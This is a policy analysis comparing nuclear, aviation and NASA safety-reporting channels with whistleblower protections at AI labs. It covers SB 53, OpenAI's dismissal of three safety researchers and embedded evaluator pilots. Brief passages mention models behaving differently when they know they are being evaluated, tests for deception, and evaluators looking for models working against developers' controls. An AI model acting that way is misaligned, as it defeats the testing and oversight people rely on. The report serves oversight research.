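| What the reporter hears | Notice that the review has ended | Monthly updates on progress and action | Findings and planned repairs, if the plant follows NRC guidance |
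| What reaches the board | Cases that Compliance escalates | All reports and responses, quarterly | Varies by company |
| Public figures | None | Yearly totals of reports to the state, from 2027 | None for the ECP, but the NRC counts allegations at each site |

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can temporarily block the company's action while the case continues, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

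AI staff who are dismissed can lose far more than a salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Foreign employees can also lose their right to stay in the United States. The act has no specific remedy for the loss of equity or of the right to stay.

The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation if a large lab breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it. The act does not apply this fine to a lab that runs its reporting channel badly. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The figures will be anonymized and combined, so readers may not be able to compare employers as they can with the NRC's figures.

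Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, according to Transformer. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Both reports can be true, because a lab can support one bill and oppose stronger ones. SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

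Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with some support from both parties. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it, and in July Ganz and Koch were still asking legislators to close gaps in existing law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

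OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not disclose what information was involved, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

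The researchers gave their own accounts in posts on X and in an open letter:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
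| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened the message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent the letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work and speak as they had before. They argued that if conduct that was normal the previous month could now end in sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and urged it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

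OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The request for clear rules is reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals. OpenAI's reporting policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct and protects reports to government bodies, but it does not specify what staff may tell an evaluator the company has invited in. SB 53 leaves this unclear too, because its list of protected recipients omits evaluators. Ganz and Koch had warned in July that employers could deny safety researchers whistleblower protection by arguing that the researchers were only doing their jobs when they raised a risk.

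### What remains disputed

OpenAI says the rules were clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing its policies during it. Both could be right if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but none for this kind of investigation. METR might know whether Korbak told it more than he should have, but it declined to comment to NPR.

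Motive is harder to establish. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing AI development. Many staff had therefore publicly disagreed with the industry's course before October, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed three people for their opinions alone. Managers may still have disliked how closely the three worked with outsiders, or enforced the rules more strictly against them than against others. To test that, someone independent would have to compare the three cases with how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

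It is also uncertain how many colleagues are now afraid. The claim comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and an anonymous staff survey would be better evidence. But the NRC's advice to explain even a justified dismissal to the workforce would still apply here. Privacy and a possible lawsuit limit what OpenAI can disclose about the three researchers, but it could still tell staff what they may share with METR.

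## How well the precedents fit AI labs

Employees at AI labs, like those at nuclear plants and aircraft makers, may know about a danger when the people who could stop the work do not. But many of the older remedies relied on things that labs lack, such as a license the government can revoke or a union that can withdraw from a program. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which resembles the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants. By early December the labs had put only part of this in place.

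### The case for borrowing

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety. They write that in disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, "the risks and hazards were well-known beforehand but not acted upon". They blame social, political and economic pressures, which software companies can also face.

They also warn against copying safety measures as rituals, arguing that companies carry out audits and fill in documents without considering how these lead to safe outcomes. They believe safety requires continual management and repair, and that no isolated practice can ensure it. They recommend senior safety roles and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers.

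The warning applies to speak-up channels too. Boeing had a reporting website and a safety management system when the FAA's expert panel found that employees were confused about how to report concerns and that some feared retaliation. A lab could set up a hotline and treat it as proof of a good safety culture.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also looked to aviation. According to The Decoder, his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* held up the FAA as a model and called for an agency that could block or withdraw AI models posing an unacceptable risk. His proposal drew on aviation's product inspections, not its channels for employee concerns. But the 737 MAX showed that inspection can depend heavily on employees. The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing and never heard the questions Boeing's employees asked about MCAS. An agency that approved AI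 models might also have to rely heavily on tests run by the labs.

### No license to lose

The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors shut until the company rebuilt its concerns program. No US agency has comparable power over an AI lab. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since Amodei was proposing to slow a race that his own company was winning.

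Organizations set up most of the older channels voluntarily. The NRC never required concerns programs, airlines choose whether to join ASAP, and NASA wrote its dissent process for its own staff. AI labs could also set up channels without being required to. The NRC's power mattered once a channel had failed, as at Millstone. California's fines for large labs, by contrast, do not cover a badly run reporting channel.

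### What a researcher stands to lose

Pilots' main incentive to report through ASAP is protection for their FAA certificates. AI researchers hold no such certificate, so no agency can offer them the same protection.

A lab could still promise not to punish honest mistakes, as airlines do under ASAP. Researchers would have reason to value this promise, because they can lose a lot if they are dismissed. But they would have to trust the lab to keep it, whereas the FAA and the union sit on an airline's ASAP committee and may notice if the airline breaks its promise.

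In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) suggest paying people who report violations of AI rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their reports. At those rates, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a lab that breaks its own framework would bring a whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. That is less than a typical Anthropic engineer reports earning in a year, and someone who informs on an employer may lose several years' pay. Beri and Baker favor a higher percentage for AI unless the penalties are large. Rewards also wouldn't encourage people to report their own errors, as they do through ASAP, since few would expect payment for that.

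### Standards that keep changing

A lab employee has to judge a release against a framework that the lab wrote and can rewrite, while a nuclear inspector can check a bolt against a published specification. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in.

The older industries' standards were less settled than this comparison suggests. NASA kept raising the amount of O-ring damage it would accept, and at Millstone, George Galatis complained that the plant had departed from its own safety report. That safety report helped him because it recorded what the company had told its regulator. Lab staff can use their lab's safety framework in the same way if the company keeps old versions and judges each decision by the version in force at the time. But Millstone's operator needed the NRC's permission to move its full core routinely, while a lab can change its framework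 without anyone's approval.

Some AI dangers are also harder for staff to see than a hole in a reactor lid. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they behave. A reassuring test result can therefore mislead the people who ran the test. Staff can't report dangers they don't notice, but they can still report what they do see, such as a missing monitor or a test that nobody ran.

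### Few unions, small teams and many secrets

Unions have a seat on most ASAP committees, and they can leave if they think a company is abusing the program, as Delta's pilots did in 2006. Unions are rare at AI labs, but staff can act together without one, as OpenAI employees did when they signed the petition for slowing AI development. A lab could also copy Millstone's employee panel, which monitored the plant's concerns office. But the panel's members worked for the company, so it was a weaker check on management than a union with its own money and lawyers.

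Small teams also make anonymity less useful. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. Nuclear plants have small teams too, and the NRC does not expect the plants to guarantee secrecy. Removing names works best in a system like NASA's for aviation, where one pilot's altitude error looks much like another's. In a small research team, people need to know that the company will not retaliate if it identifies them.

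Secrecy also limits whom employees can ask for advice. A nuclear worker can take a safety concern to any NRC employee, but an AI researcher who consults an outside expert may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed is partly about what staff could tell outsiders. Aerospace has worked under stricter secrecy. Before the flight, NASA could have given Columbia's managers clearance to learn what military cameras could show. A lab could similarly choose trusted outsiders in advance and let any employee consult them.

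### One skipped test, four designs

Suppose a lab's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. On Wednesday, a safety tester learns that nobody has run this test on a model due for release on Friday. The manager in charge decided results from an earlier version were close enough, and the framework is unclear about whether that is allowed. Each of the four designs would handle this case differently.

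Under a nuclear ECP, an investigator would take the tester's statement that day, withhold her name and pass on the urgent facts before finishing the inquiry. At a plant, those facts would go to control-room operators, who decide whether they can rely on the equipment. At an AI lab, the process would stall unless someone had similar authority over releases. Otherwise, the investigator might confirm that the company should have run the test only weeks later, when the public was already using the model. The tester could also report to California's attorney general, but that office does not approve releases.

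**An ASAP committee.** This design would stall early, because ASAP mainly handles people's own mistakes and the tester has made none. If an engineer had forgotten the test, the committee could accept the engineer's report and recommend a better release checklist. But the manager skipped the test on purpose. Under the FAA's rules, the manager's protection would depend on whether they knew the framework prohibited this. An engineer who knowingly broke the rule on the manager's orders could lose protection too, like the mechanic who used an unapproved lubricant. Even if the committee took the case, it could only recommend that the company delay the release.

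**NASA's dissent process** fits best, because the tester is objecting to a decision the company can still reverse. A technical authority who does not report to the release manager would help her present her case. In urgent cases the two sides can argue in person and do the paperwork later, so senior managers could hear the dispute on Thursday. They would have to record their decision, and she could appeal as far as the chief executive. If the chief executive cared more about the release date, the dissent would end there, because nobody outside the company would hear a further appeal. She would also have to give her name. And if a lab's safety experts all answered to the people releasing the model, nobody could serve as the technical authority.

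Under a typical lab policy like OpenAI's, the tester could report anonymously. Compliance staff would then decide whether to treat the matter as misconduct or as a safety concern. If they treated it as a safety concern, they would check whether the right person had made the decision with enough information. A manager who had the authority and had read the earlier results might pass that check even if the new model was dangerous. The policy sets no deadline for the review, so it might not finish by Friday. California requires a quarterly report to directors, but that could also come too late. The law would probably protect the tester's job, since she had reason to believe that the lab was breaking its framework, but it would not stop the release.

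### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker tried to find out what happens to people who do speak up. They took a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about each case. Because some facts were missing, they gave many results as ranges:

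| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Speaking up harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

Fear and a sense that reporting was futile were about equally common, which suggests that labs need to protect their staff and show them that reports lead to action. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside it. Many had apparently tried an internal route and found it inadequate.

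The researchers included only people whose reports succeeded and chose them from lists of well-known cases, so these figures do not show the odds for an ordinary employee who reports a problem. Such lists are unlikely to include someone who gave up or whose manager fixed the problem the same week. Beri and Baker think this selection partly explains why so few sought anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. There are also only 30 cases, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points.

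AI labs also differ from the organizations in the sample. The median organization had about 38,000 employees, far more than a typical lab. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years, so even a slow reporting channel could have done some good, but a lab can release several models in that time.

Beri and Baker want an industry-wide office that would receive reports about AI companies, protect the people who submit them and pay rewards. The office would need enough expert staff to act quickly. The SEC received almost 25,000 reports in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say the team that sorts the reports is badly understaffed.

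### From resident inspectors to embedded evaluators

Resident inspectors work full time at nuclear plants and do not have to wait for an employee to complain. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed something similar for AI. Each leading lab would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei cited bank supervisors as the precedent, not nuclear inspectors, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

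The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for placing outside evaluators inside AI labs. Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator inside the lab could check, for example, whether monitoring covers every system in use.

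Anthropic moved first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had started talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots involving Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than outside assessment.

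The nonprofit Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, in a six-week pilot due to start in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | NRC resident inspectors | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Full time, continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
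| Access to records | Routinely review new problem reports | Transluce can ask for more than the agreed material, and OpenAI decides |
| Talking to staff | Any worker can approach them | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
| Publication | The NRC publishes its findings | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
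| If the company resists | The NRC can issue orders and fines | Transluce can go to a board committee and tell the public what OpenAI refused |

The rule on conversations matters most for employees who want to raise concerns. Under these terms, the tester who found the skipped test could not discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved her as a contact. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

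Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they may ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

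The pilots give OpenAI's board information it might not otherwise receive. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise disagreements with the committee directly. OpenAI's reporting policy gives employees no such direct route. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Anthropic promised broader access, but its choice of evaluator drew criticism. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has only about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to lab staff, and that Anthropic can remove it at any time. METR itself discloses the social ties, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The objection about removal is the hardest to answer, because it would apply to any evaluator a lab invited in. METR could publicize its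 removal, which would embarrass Anthropic, but a nuclear company has no power to remove the NRC's inspectors.

A law could close this gap. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. Amodei also wants outside audits by either a federal agency or a government-licensed organization, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). For evaluators to serve as a channel for raising concerns, the law would also have to let any employee talk to them without the company's approval.
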